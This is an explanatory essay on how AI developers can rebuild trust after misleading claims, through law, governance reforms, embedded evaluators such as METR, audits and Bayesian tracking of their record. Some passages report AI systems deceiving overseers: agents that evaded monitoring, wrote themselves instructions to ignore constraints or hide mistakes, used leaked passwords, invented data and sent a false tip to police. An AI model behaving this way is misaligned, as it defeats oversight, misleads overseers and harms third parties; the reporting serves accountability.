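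These are allegations. A lawsuit is not evidence that they are true, and a settlement might not be either. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, which ended a trial and settled claims by nearly every state. A company may settle to avoid the risk of losing even if it did nothing wrong, or to stop more evidence of its guilt from coming out. A court case is most useful to outsiders when it forces a company to hand over internal documents that show what it knew when it made its claims. If the company settles early and those documents stay secret, the public may not learn whether anyone lied, even if the payment is large.

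Several kinds of US law can punish a false claim about an AI model.

| Law | Statements it covers | What the other side must usually show |
|---|---|---|
| State consumer protection laws | Claims to consumers | The claim was deceptive; many states do not require intent |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | The registration documents for a share offering | An important statement was false or misleading; intent is unnecessary |
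| The SEC's Rule 10b-5 | Any public statement that affects investors | The company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and investors lost money as a result |
| California's frontier AI law | Claims about catastrophic risk, and large developers' claims about following their own safety frameworks | An important statement was false or misleading, and was not a reasonable one made in good faith |

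The two securities laws have mattered more to Anthropic since it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. If its registration documents contained an important false statement about safety, people who bought shares in the offering at $83 could sue without proving that anyone had lied. If the price then fell to $60 because the truth came out, they could claim up to $23 a share. Rule 10b-5 also covers statements outside formal filings, so a false benchmark score in a launch post could lead to a lawsuit if it was important enough to move the share price.

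These laws protect only investors, who can't sue until the truth has come out and they have lost money as a result. If a developer falsely says that it has tested a model for dangerous abilities and nobody finds out, shareholders have no loss to sue over.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it does not cover an inflated coding score. The Act also penalises the largest developers for failing to follow their own published safety frameworks, which gives some voluntary promises legal force. But they may change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The maximum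 penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the developers that face it, since they all have revenues above $500 million. A finding that a company had misled the public about catastrophic risk would probably hurt it far more than the fine.

### Whether liability discourages candour

A lawyer would object to much of the strong admission described earlier. The sentences about the engineer's warning, for example, would help investors prove the knowledge or recklessness that Rule 10b-5 requires.

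The law can also favour vague statements over precise ones. Courts tend to treat "we take safety seriously" as a slogan that no reasonable investor would rely on, whereas "we tested every model for a month" can be shown to be false. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled that investors can sue over half-truths, but not pure silence, under the part of Rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements. A developer that publishes nothing about its test runs may therefore face less legal risk than one that publishes only the best of ten. That is the right outcome for customers who would have believed that result, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to publish less.

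Evidence from restatements supports the lawyers' concern. Companies that announced corrections less prominently faced fewer lawsuits, even after researchers allowed for how serious the errors were. But silence is also legally risky, because once a lawsuit begins, the other side can usually demand the engineer's message, and a jury may react worse to a company that hid it. Regulators may also be more lenient with open companies, which would fit the finding that the SEC less often punished companies whose internal investigations had independent leaders.

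How much an admission costs also depends on what the law requires people to prove. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) describes proposals to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, as many places do with the owners of tigers. If victims do not have to prove carelessness, admitting it does less to weaken a company's legal defence. Strict liability could therefore make companies more open about what went wrong, although they would still have a reason to deny that their model caused the harm. Admitting carelessness would remain expensive under fault-based liability, which Amodei prefers in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Amodei argues, however, that complying with AI regulations should not protect a company from being sued.

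Governments can also require companies to disclose incidents. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's AI agents had filled in visa applications and sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and that the company told the authorities months later. The delay may have had nothing to do with fear of liability, because Anthropic seems to have discovered the incidents only recently, while searching old logs. The White House responded by ordering the leading developers to disclose such incidents immediately. People will probably learn about more incidents, but each report will be weaker evidence of a company's honesty because it was compulsory.

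A developer can be candid without giving up its legal defence. It can publish what it did, when and with what result, and leave a court to decide whether that broke the law. It can also fix the fault straight away, since US federal courts generally do not admit a later repair as evidence of earlier carelessness. If it settles a lawsuit, it can agree to publish the facts as well as pay, so that customers learn what the money was for.

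## Changing governance and letting outsiders check

Refunds, dismissals and fines deal with false claims a company has already made. Structural changes, meaning lasting changes in rules, incentives, oversight or outside access, are supposed to make future false claims harder to publish or easier to catch. Accounting researchers have studied whether such changes work and whether investors then believe the company.

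### Better boards after fraud

In *Restoring Trust after Fraud* (2005), David Farber studied 87 companies that the SEC had accused of fraudulently manipulating their accounts. In the year before the fraud came to light, these companies had fewer outside directors than a control group. Their audit committees, the part of the board that oversees the accounts, met less often and had fewer financial experts. Their chief executives were more likely to chair the board.

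Three years after the fraud came to light, the companies had about as many outside directors as the control group, and their audit committees met more often. But no more analysts followed them than before, and large investors such as pension funds held no more of their shares. Farber concluded that the companies still had a credibility problem. However, those that improved their governance had better share returns than those that didn't, even after Farber allowed for differences in profits.

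These results are compatible if shareholders liked the new boards for reasons other than honesty, such as tighter control of spending. Managers who reform their boards may also run better companies in general.

Farber did not test whether the companies misstated their accounts less often after the reforms. The study counted directors and meetings, which outsiders can see, but a dishonest chief executive can recruit friendly outside directors and hold more meetings. A board or trust may also leave its powers unused. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report but had not.

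### Fixing the controls

Internal controls are the routine checks that stop wrong figures from reaching the accounts, such as requiring a second person to approve an entry. Since 2004, US law has required larger listed companies to report on their controls and have an auditor check them.

In *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality*, Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2008) used these reports to compare the quality of companies' accruals. A company's accruals are poor if, for example, it records $10 million that customers owe it but collects only $8 million. Companies that reported weak controls had worse accruals than companies that did not. When auditors confirmed that a company had fixed its controls, its accruals improved compared with those of companies that had not fixed theirs.

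This is better evidence than a count of directors, because it concerns the accounts themselves. It also suggests which breaches controls can prevent. The companies with weak controls had unusually large accruals in both directions, so some of their errors made profits look too low. Managers who wanted to deceive investors would mostly have pushed profits up. The researchers therefore thought weak controls led mainly to honest mistakes, so their results are less useful for judging whether better controls would stop a chief executive determined to lie.

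A similar comparison could help someone investigating an AI developer. If a developer has corrected eight benchmark scores and every correction lowered the score, chance is a poor explanation. If errors were equally likely to raise or lower a score, all eight corrections would be downward only once in 256 cases. But that pattern does not prove deceit, because engineers tend to recheck disappointing scores and accept pleasing ones, so even an honest team will publish more errors in its own favour. A useful control would require the team to recheck good results as thoroughly as bad ones.

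### A model of organisational repair

Nicole Gillespie and Graham Dietz set out how an organisation can combine such reforms with its public response in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009). Their model has four stages:

- **Immediate response.** The organisation acknowledges the failure, expresses regret, promises an investigation and deals with any cause it already knows about.
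- **Diagnosis.** It finds out what went wrong throughout the organisation, promptly and openly.
- **Reform.** It changes whatever the diagnosis identified, and apologises and makes amends where it is at fault.
- **Evaluation.** It checks whether the reforms worked and publishes the answer.

Gillespie and Dietz argue that to repair trust, an organisation must both constrain the behaviour that caused the failure, which they call distrust regulation, and give people positive evidence of its competence, integrity and goodwill. Controls alone may prevent another false score without giving anyone a reason to think well of the developer, and demonstrating goodwill alone leaves the cause of the failure in place.

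They also treat an organisation as a system whose parts signal to staff how to behave. Suppose a developer requires staff to publish the average of ten runs, but still pays a bonus to any team whose model comes first on a leaderboard. The rule and the bonus conflict, so staff may obey the rule but look for a benchmark it does not cover.

The model draws on earlier research and is mainly about regaining employees' trust. It is a set of proposals, so it cannot show how much each stage contributes. The evaluation stage is probably the easiest to skip, because journalists have usually stopped covering the story by then.

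### What strict rules did at Siemens

Siemens reformed under unusually heavy pressure. German police searched its offices in 2006, and in 2008 it agreed to pay US and German authorities about $1.6 billion. The SEC alleged that the company had paid officials at least 4,283 bribes, totaling about $1.4 billion. Siemens replaced its chief executive and chairman, expanded its compliance staff and accepted an outside monitor, the former German finance minister Theo Waigel.

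In a case study, *Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations*, Eberl, Geiger and Assländer (2015) found that the stricter rules reassured outsiders but frustrated employees. They argue that strict, general rules reassure outsiders, but employees need some discretion to apply them to a particular customer in a particular country. They recommend managing the formal rules together with the informal habits people actually follow.

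This evidence comes from one company that police, prosecutors and a monitor were watching, so the rules may not have been the only thing that reassured outsiders. But the strain on employees is a warning that people may not follow strict rules properly under pressure. If a rule requires three signatures before anyone can publish a score, and a launch is due on Friday, someone may sign without reading, and the rule would still look strict from outside. Before announcing a control, a developer should try it on a real launch, ask the people who followed it where they skipped steps or rushed, and fix those parts.

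### When the contract gets the credit

Strict controls can also hinder trust. In two experiments described in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust*, Malhotra and Murnighan (2002) found that when a binding contract made people cooperate, their partners attributed the cooperation to the contract rather than to the people, so trust was less likely to develop. Partners gave people more of the credit when the contract was non-binding.

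The partners reasoned correctly, since good behavior reveals little about character when it is required. But if the law forces a developer to publish all its test runs, its customers at least know what happened in them.

Outside checks are enough for many purposes. Hawley argues that we may need only reliability from organisations, and a customer with accurate scores can choose between two coding models without judging either company's character. But checks can end or miss something important. Nobody has seen how the company behaves without them, so years of accurate scores under compulsory disclosure are little evidence of whether it would stay honest if the requirement lapsed.

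A company can invite an outside check that it cannot easily cancel. Choosing to do so is some evidence of good character, and the check still works if the company's character is poor. How well AI companies' current arrangements achieve this depends on who pays for the check, who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator can see, who can block publication, and what happens after a bad finding.

### METR inside Anthropic

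In September 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and that it was "unilaterally committing to this step now". Anthropic had also used the word "unilaterally" in 2023 about the pause commitment that it later withdrew.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the material privately and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees began working inside Anthropic, and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still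 require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A report that METR published three weeks later shows how much that exception can matter. METR began it in August, before the announcement, to find out whether Anthropic's progress was speeding up and how much of any speedup was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

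Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. One analysis of an index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times the old rate, but other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

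Readers cannot find out why METR settled on two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where it had relied on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Even so, it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

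Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). His argument is fair, because if AI is speeding up AI research, explaining how publicly could speed it up everywhere. A company would also make this argument if the redacted evidence were merely embarrassing, and only METR can tell readers whether it was sensitive or just embarrassing.

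METR's access had limits too. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself, so it might not have noticed if a record was wrong.

### What the August report left out

METR also compared Anthropic's public Risk Report from August with the private version. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Brinsa writes, the company's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

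*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but a doubled rate of progress was one of the conditions for crossing a danger threshold in Anthropic's own policy. Most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would have assumed the company was comfortably below the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

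The public sentence was defensible given Anthropic's central estimate, but it was selective, because a reader of the private version would have been less reassured. That makes it a mild breach, though nobody could have discovered it from the public report. METR found the breach within about three months because it could read both versions.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's findings may have prompted the statement, though Anthropic also had its own private estimates and strong legal reasons to be accurate in the filing. Anthropic was more candid with investors in November than it had been with the public in August.

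### Is METR independent enough?

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so a developer could not pressure it by threatening to stop paying. It is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks,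 unlike AI companies, cannot ask their supervisors to leave.

METR's record suggests that it is not merely a friendly evaluator. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticized the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic then gave METR more access, which a company looking for an easy evaluator would have been less likely to do. But an evaluator that fears losing access can still soften a finding without outsiders noticing, and two critical reports can't rule that out.

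METR's terms have also improved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise with several companies, any of which could withdraw partway through. METR marked redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without a note. In both November reports, METR described all the redactions that were important to its conclusions, so readers at least know where those gaps are.

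Giving outsiders this much access creates a security risk. In August, METR disclosed two incidents in which attackers stole a key to public models and probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive.

### An evaluator that Anthropic pays

Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

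US companies pay their own financial auditors, but an audit committee of independent directors chooses the firm, a public board inspects its work, and the law bars it from selling many other services to the same client. Congress added these protections after Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is therefore a bigger concern than the fee. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint group to sell Claude to large businesses and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. A harsh report on Claude's safety could hurt Accenture's sales. A month after announcing the Accenture deal, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend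 on Anthropic for its survival, but the staff who do the testing and the staff who sell Claude may feel more dependent on it.

### OpenAI reports on itself

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out how the company would investigate and disclose cases of its models acting against human intentions. It released six reports the same day, covering behaviour from the previous six months.

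*“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incidents OpenAI disclosed. One unreleased model wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries of its own work, including some to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Another model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, used one while looking for companies' earnings figures, and invented the figures it still could not find. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and make up missing data.

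A company that cared only about its image would have been reluctant to publish these six reports. But all six cases involved research models or training runs, so admitting them did not directly undermine a product on sale. Outsiders can't rerun the tests on models they have never had. OpenAI also chooses which cases meet its criteria, so the six reports could cover nearly everything it found or only a small fraction.

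OpenAI can report only what it notices. In a separate project, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that when their tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its runs of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

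That project probably made the incident reports more reliable than the reporting framework alone could have. Customers still do not know how many cases OpenAI leaves out, but the outside testers found a gap in its monitoring and OpenAI closed it.

### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

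These companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is awkward because an auditor compares what a company does with a standard. By contrast, US accounting had a widely used framework for internal controls from 1992, twelve years before the law made auditors check those controls. The month's gap is short, and auditors could spend it learning how the companies work. But each company could also agree a narrow scope with its auditor in January and then resist widening it.

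Even a good standard would leave a problem that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that AI companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its procedures without learning whether they reduce the danger. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Publishing it would also let other scientists judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

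METR's November assessment only partly passed that test because Anthropic had removed so much of the evidence. A conventional audit might reveal even less, since financial auditors usually publish an opinion and keep their working papers private.

### The arrangements compared

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | OpenAI's incident reports | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Anthropic | OpenAI | The companies, if they pay the auditors they hire |
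| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody; OpenAI reports on itself | Each company |
| What the evaluator can see | Internal data, tools and staff, though Anthropic could refuse requests in the autumn assessment | Access comparable to an employee's, with no common standard | OpenAI sees what its monitoring catches; the public sees what OpenAI publishes | Whatever each company agrees with its auditor, unless later standards settle it |
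| Who can block publication | Nobody can block the conclusions; Anthropic can redact evidence | No common standard for reporting | OpenAI | Depends on each company's agreement with its auditor |
| What follows a bad finding | METR can publish it, but cannot make Anthropic act | Anthropic decides what to do | OpenAI decides what to do | The commitments are voluntary |
| Weakest point | Readers cannot see most of the key evidence | The evaluator also sells Claude | Nobody outside knows what OpenAI left out | Companies hire auditors before the minimum standards are due |

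A developer could fix several of these weaknesses by contract, without waiting for a law. It could grant an evaluator access for a fixed term, such as three years, and give up the right to end it early. The evaluator could publish a list of every request the developer refused. Where the developer redacts evidence for commercial reasons, a second evaluator or a government body could read the full version and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The developer could promise to answer each finding in writing within 30 days, saying what it will change or why it disagrees.

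Those terms would be riskier than the current ones for a company with something to hide. They would also help with the strain Siemens experienced, because an evaluator who works beside the staff for three years can see which controls they follow and which they only sign.

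## Judging whether renewed trust is warranted

After a developer has apologised, corrected its score and given an evaluator access, outsiders still have to decide whether to believe its next claim. They can start by looking at what other companies did after correcting themselves.

### How often companies restate again

Many companies that restate their accounts do it more than once. Files, Sharp and Thompson (2014) found in *Empirical evidence on repeat restatements* that 38% of the restating companies in their sample restated at least twice between 2002 and 2008. Of those, 31%, or about 12% of the whole sample, restated three or more times.

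For comparison, about 3% of companies a year had to reissue their accounts between 2005 and 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025). At that rate, a typical company has about a 19% chance of doing so at least once in seven years. The two figures cover different years and may count different kinds of restatement, but a company that has restated once seems considerably more likely than others to restate again.

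A second restatement may correct old errors rather than new ones. Files, Sharp and Thompson found that companies often restated the same periods several times, especially when their managers had other problems. Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* that a misstatement generally persists until someone detects and corrects it. A company that fixes one error and overlooks another will therefore keep publishing the second. Most repeat restatements probably don't involve fraud. A US Treasury study found that fraud was a factor in only 2% of restatements in 2006, although the broader test for irregularities described earlier would count more.

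When an AI developer corrects a wrong score, observers should check when it first published that score. For example, a developer might reform its testing in March and correct another score in June. If it published that score the previous year, its first search for errors was incomplete. If it published the score in May, the reforms failed to prevent a new error.

Companies that changed auditors before announcing their restatement were less likely to restate again. A new auditor may also find old errors. The PCAOB reports that just under 30% of reissuances followed a change of auditor in the previous year, while only 11% of companies change auditors in a typical year. Several corrections soon after an AI developer brings in a new evaluator can therefore be a good sign.

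Correcting past accounts does not by itself make later ones better. *A re-examination of accruals quality following restatements* (Herly, Bartholdy and Thinggaard, 2020) compared 1,534 companies that restated once between 2000 and 2014 with a matched control group. The quality of the restating companies' accruals improved no more than the control group's, even after fraud or an SEC investigation. The sample excluded companies that restated repeatedly, which should have made the results look better. Only the companies whose share prices fell furthest improved more than the control group. Outsiders should therefore be slow to assume that an AI developer has reformed if it suffered few consequences for its misrepresentation.

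Low repeat rates can also mislead. US authorities had prosecuted 240 companies for foreign bribery by 2021, but only 13 of them (about 5%) twice, according to Today's General Counsel's *How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (2021). Some of the other 227 may have reformed, but bribery is hard to detect, so others may have hidden later bribes better. Similarly, if nobody reruns the tests behind an AI developer's scores, no repeat misrepresentation will be recorded, even if one occurs.

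### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a new fact should change a belief. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI developers.

Suppose an outsider is 80% sure that a developer is reliable, meaning that its people and procedures normally produce true claims. Imagine 1,000 developers like it, 800 of them reliable. In a given year, 5% of the reliable ones and 50% of the unreliable ones commit a breach. Among those that commit a breach, 90% of the reliable ones and 80% of the unreliable ones would apologise, but only 60% of the reliable ones and 10% of the unreliable ones would accept an auditor free to publish anything it finds.

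| | Reliable developers | Unreliable developers | Chance that one of them is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any breach | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| After a breach | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| After a breach and an apology | 36 | 80 | 31% |
| After a breach and accepting the auditor | 24 | 10 | 71% |

The apology barely changes the outsider's belief that the developer is reliable, because nearly every developer would make one, but accepting the auditor changes it a lot. Only 16 of the 106 developers that refuse the auditor are reliable, so a refusal should lower the outsider's belief from 29% to 15%.

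The same calculation is shorter with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the act if reliable ÷ chance of the act if unreliable)

Odds of 4 to 1 that the developer is reliable fall to 0.4 to 1 after the breach. If the developer then accepts the auditor, the odds rise sixfold to 2.4 to 1, a 71% probability that it is reliable. The strength of this evidence depends only on how many times more likely reliable developers are to accept than unreliable ones, so an act that 6% of reliable developers and 1% of unreliable ones would perform is equally strong evidence.

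The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Belief after the breach | Belief after accepting the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 71% |
| The outsider starts at 50% | 9% | 38% |
| The outsider starts at 95% | 66% | 92% |
| The breach was a lie that only 1% of reliable developers would tell | 7% | 32% |
| 40% of unreliable developers would accept the auditor | 29% | 38% |
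| The law makes every developer accept the auditor | 29% | 29% |

The starting belief is the hardest number to justify, and sensible people may choose different ones. They should at least agree on whether each fact raises or lowers that belief. An outsider can try several sets of numbers to see whether the decision changes and, if it does, which assumption to investigate.

Whether 71% is high enough depends on how much a customer would lose by trusting an unreliable developer, compared with what it would gain by trusting a reliable one. A software firm that would lose twice as much as it would gain can expect to benefit from trusting the developer if the chance of reliability is above 67%. For a hospital that would lose ten times as much as it would gain, the chance must be above 91%.

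### When a clean audit adds nothing

The audit's result is separate evidence. Suppose the auditor in the example reports no problems, and that 95% of reliable developers would get such a report.

If the auditor can read the logs of every test run, perhaps only 30% of unreliable developers would pass. A clean report would then raise the outsider's belief that the developer is reliable from 71% to 88%. But if the developer that published only the best of its ten runs shows the auditor only that run, the outsider's belief should stay at 71%, because an unreliable developer would pass as often as a reliable one.

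If an audit can't detect a problem, repeating it gives no evidence that the problem is absent, even if every report is clean. Even a fairly good audit adds less evidence each time the auditor repeats it with the same method, because the method will probably miss the same problems again.

When an audit reports no problems, readers should ask which false claims the auditor could have caught. A third party can test this by inserting a few wrong scores into the records without telling the auditor, then publishing how many the auditor found.

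### Five measures to follow

An outsider who follows a developer for several years needs specific measures as well as a general impression. These five are proposals, and a developer could game each of them.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How a developer could game it | A defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction gap | Reported score minus the score that outsiders get | Invite outsiders to rerun only tests whose answers the model has memorised | Outsiders choose the tests and write new questions |
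| Errors found first | Share of known errors that the developer reported before an outsider raised them | Announce many trivial errors | Count only errors that would change a reader's conclusion |
| Days to correction | Days from the first warning to the public correction | Start counting only once it has "confirmed" the error | An evaluator dates the first warning from internal messages |
| Costly commitments kept | Share of commitments kept when breaking them would have saved time or money | Promise only easy things, or weaken a promise before it comes due | Count weakened and withdrawn promises separately |
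| Unwelcome findings | Number of outside findings published over the developer's objections | Allow mild criticism and block serious criticism | The evaluator lists every dispute and redaction |

The gap between a developer's reported score and an independent reproduction is useful only if both were measured with the same harness. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points because the harnesses were different.

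The share of a developer's known errors that it found before outsiders did means little unless outsiders have enough access to its models to find errors themselves. A developer could reach 100% by denying them that access.

Accounting research gives some support for measuring how quickly developers correct their errors. *The Timeliness of Restatement Disclosures and Financial Reporting Credibility* found that investors' belief in later earnings fell less at companies that detected their errors sooner. Companies with independent boards and more analysts following them detected errors faster, but the size of the error made no detectable difference to speed. This suggests that speed partly reflects how closely a company is watched. A developer that hurries may also publish a second wrong number, so outsiders should count how many corrections later had to be revised.

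Most developers face few commitments in a year that require a sacrifice, so one result can greatly change the percentage. It is better to list each case and what the developer had to give up to keep its promise. Anthropic's six-week training delay would not belong on the list, because no commitment required it.

The number of unwelcome findings an evaluator reports is the hardest evidence to interpret. An evaluator that reports none may have found nothing bad, or may have been afraid to say so. A high number could mean that the developer is behaving badly but allows criticism, which is still better than behaving equally badly in secret.

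Someone who follows only one measure of a company's conduct could wrongly conclude that its reforms have worked. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of US corporate prosecutions, examined agreements that let companies avoid conviction in return for reforms. Compared with companies that pleaded guilty, those with agreements were less likely to be punished for later crimes or accounting misconduct, but they had more regulatory violations.

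### What opinion surveys show

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, fewer than a third of Americans said they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The share with some or a lot of trust was 31% in the Bentley-Gallup (2025) survey, up 10 points since 2023. It then fell to 27%, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. These questions covered businesses in general, most of which do not develop AI models.

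*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that in February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. But a party gap had opened since then, with 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans now lacking confidence. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that in a November Pew survey, 33% of Americans had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's interests, a smaller share than for any other group the survey asked about.

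Trust in individual companies has changed for reasons that may have little to do with their honesty. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios (2026) reported that the gap had reached 12 points by 2026, although both groups were judging the same company.

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, found that net trust in Google's Gemini rose six points in the year to April 2026. Google had deleted its pledge not to work on weapons shortly before that year began. Net trust in Meta AI fell five points in the year after the Llama 4 affair, but trust in Perplexity, which was not involved, fell slightly more.

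Many people have no firm opinion to measure. In the same report, 73% of Americans had no opinion or did not know whether they trusted Anthropic. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports another survey, in which more than three in four young Americans said they did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI. The surveys covered different age groups and asked different questions, and people who have never heard of an executive may say they don't trust him if they have to choose.

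In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys about AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. Roser left out polls that anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked randomly recruited people the same question, the figure was 3%.

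Public opinion can also change faster than companies do. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reported that AI's net favourability rose from −9 to +1 in a month. Some of that rise may be chance, and liking AI is different from trusting its developers. But even if trust in developers had risen by ten points, few developers could have reformed and proved it in that time.

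A popular product or a good advertising campaign can raise trust in reliable and unreliable developers alike. If trust is equally likely to rise whether or not the developer is reliable, the ratio in the calculation is one, and the outsider's belief about the developer's reliability should not change. Laughlin found that only 13% of Americans thought AI companies were upfront about their products' limits and risks. If that figure doubled, more people would believe the companies were being frank, but the companies could still be hiding more than before.

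Surveys would be more useful if researchers also ranked developers on the five measures and checked whether people trust the better ones more.

### How long to wait

CPA Practice Advisor reported that investors' belief in company accounts took 11 quarters to recover after irregularities, but only four or five at companies that took remedial measures. An outsider cannot use these figures to judge when renewed trust is warranted, because they only measure when investors' belief returned.

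Counting the times a developer could have been caught lying makes more sense than counting months. In the example, 95% of reliable developers and 50% of unreliable ones get through a year without a breach. Suppose the same percentages apply to each new release, and that outsiders can check every release thoroughly. Four clean releases in a row would raise the outsider's belief from 29% to 84%, slightly above its level before the breach. That takes a year if the developer releases a model every quarter, but four years if it releases one a year.

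A short clean record leaves room for doubt. If outsiders check ten of a developer's scores and find none false, about 26% of its scores could still be false, because a developer with that rate would pass ten checks about one time in 20. After 30 clean checks, the equivalent rate is just under 10%.

The calculation also depends on the developer behaving the same whether or not anyone is paying attention. A dishonest developer has good reason to be careful in the year after a scandal, so the wait should include some releases after journalists have lost interest. It should also include at least one occasion when honesty put the developer at a disadvantage, such as a launch at which it published a checked score that was worse than a competitor's.

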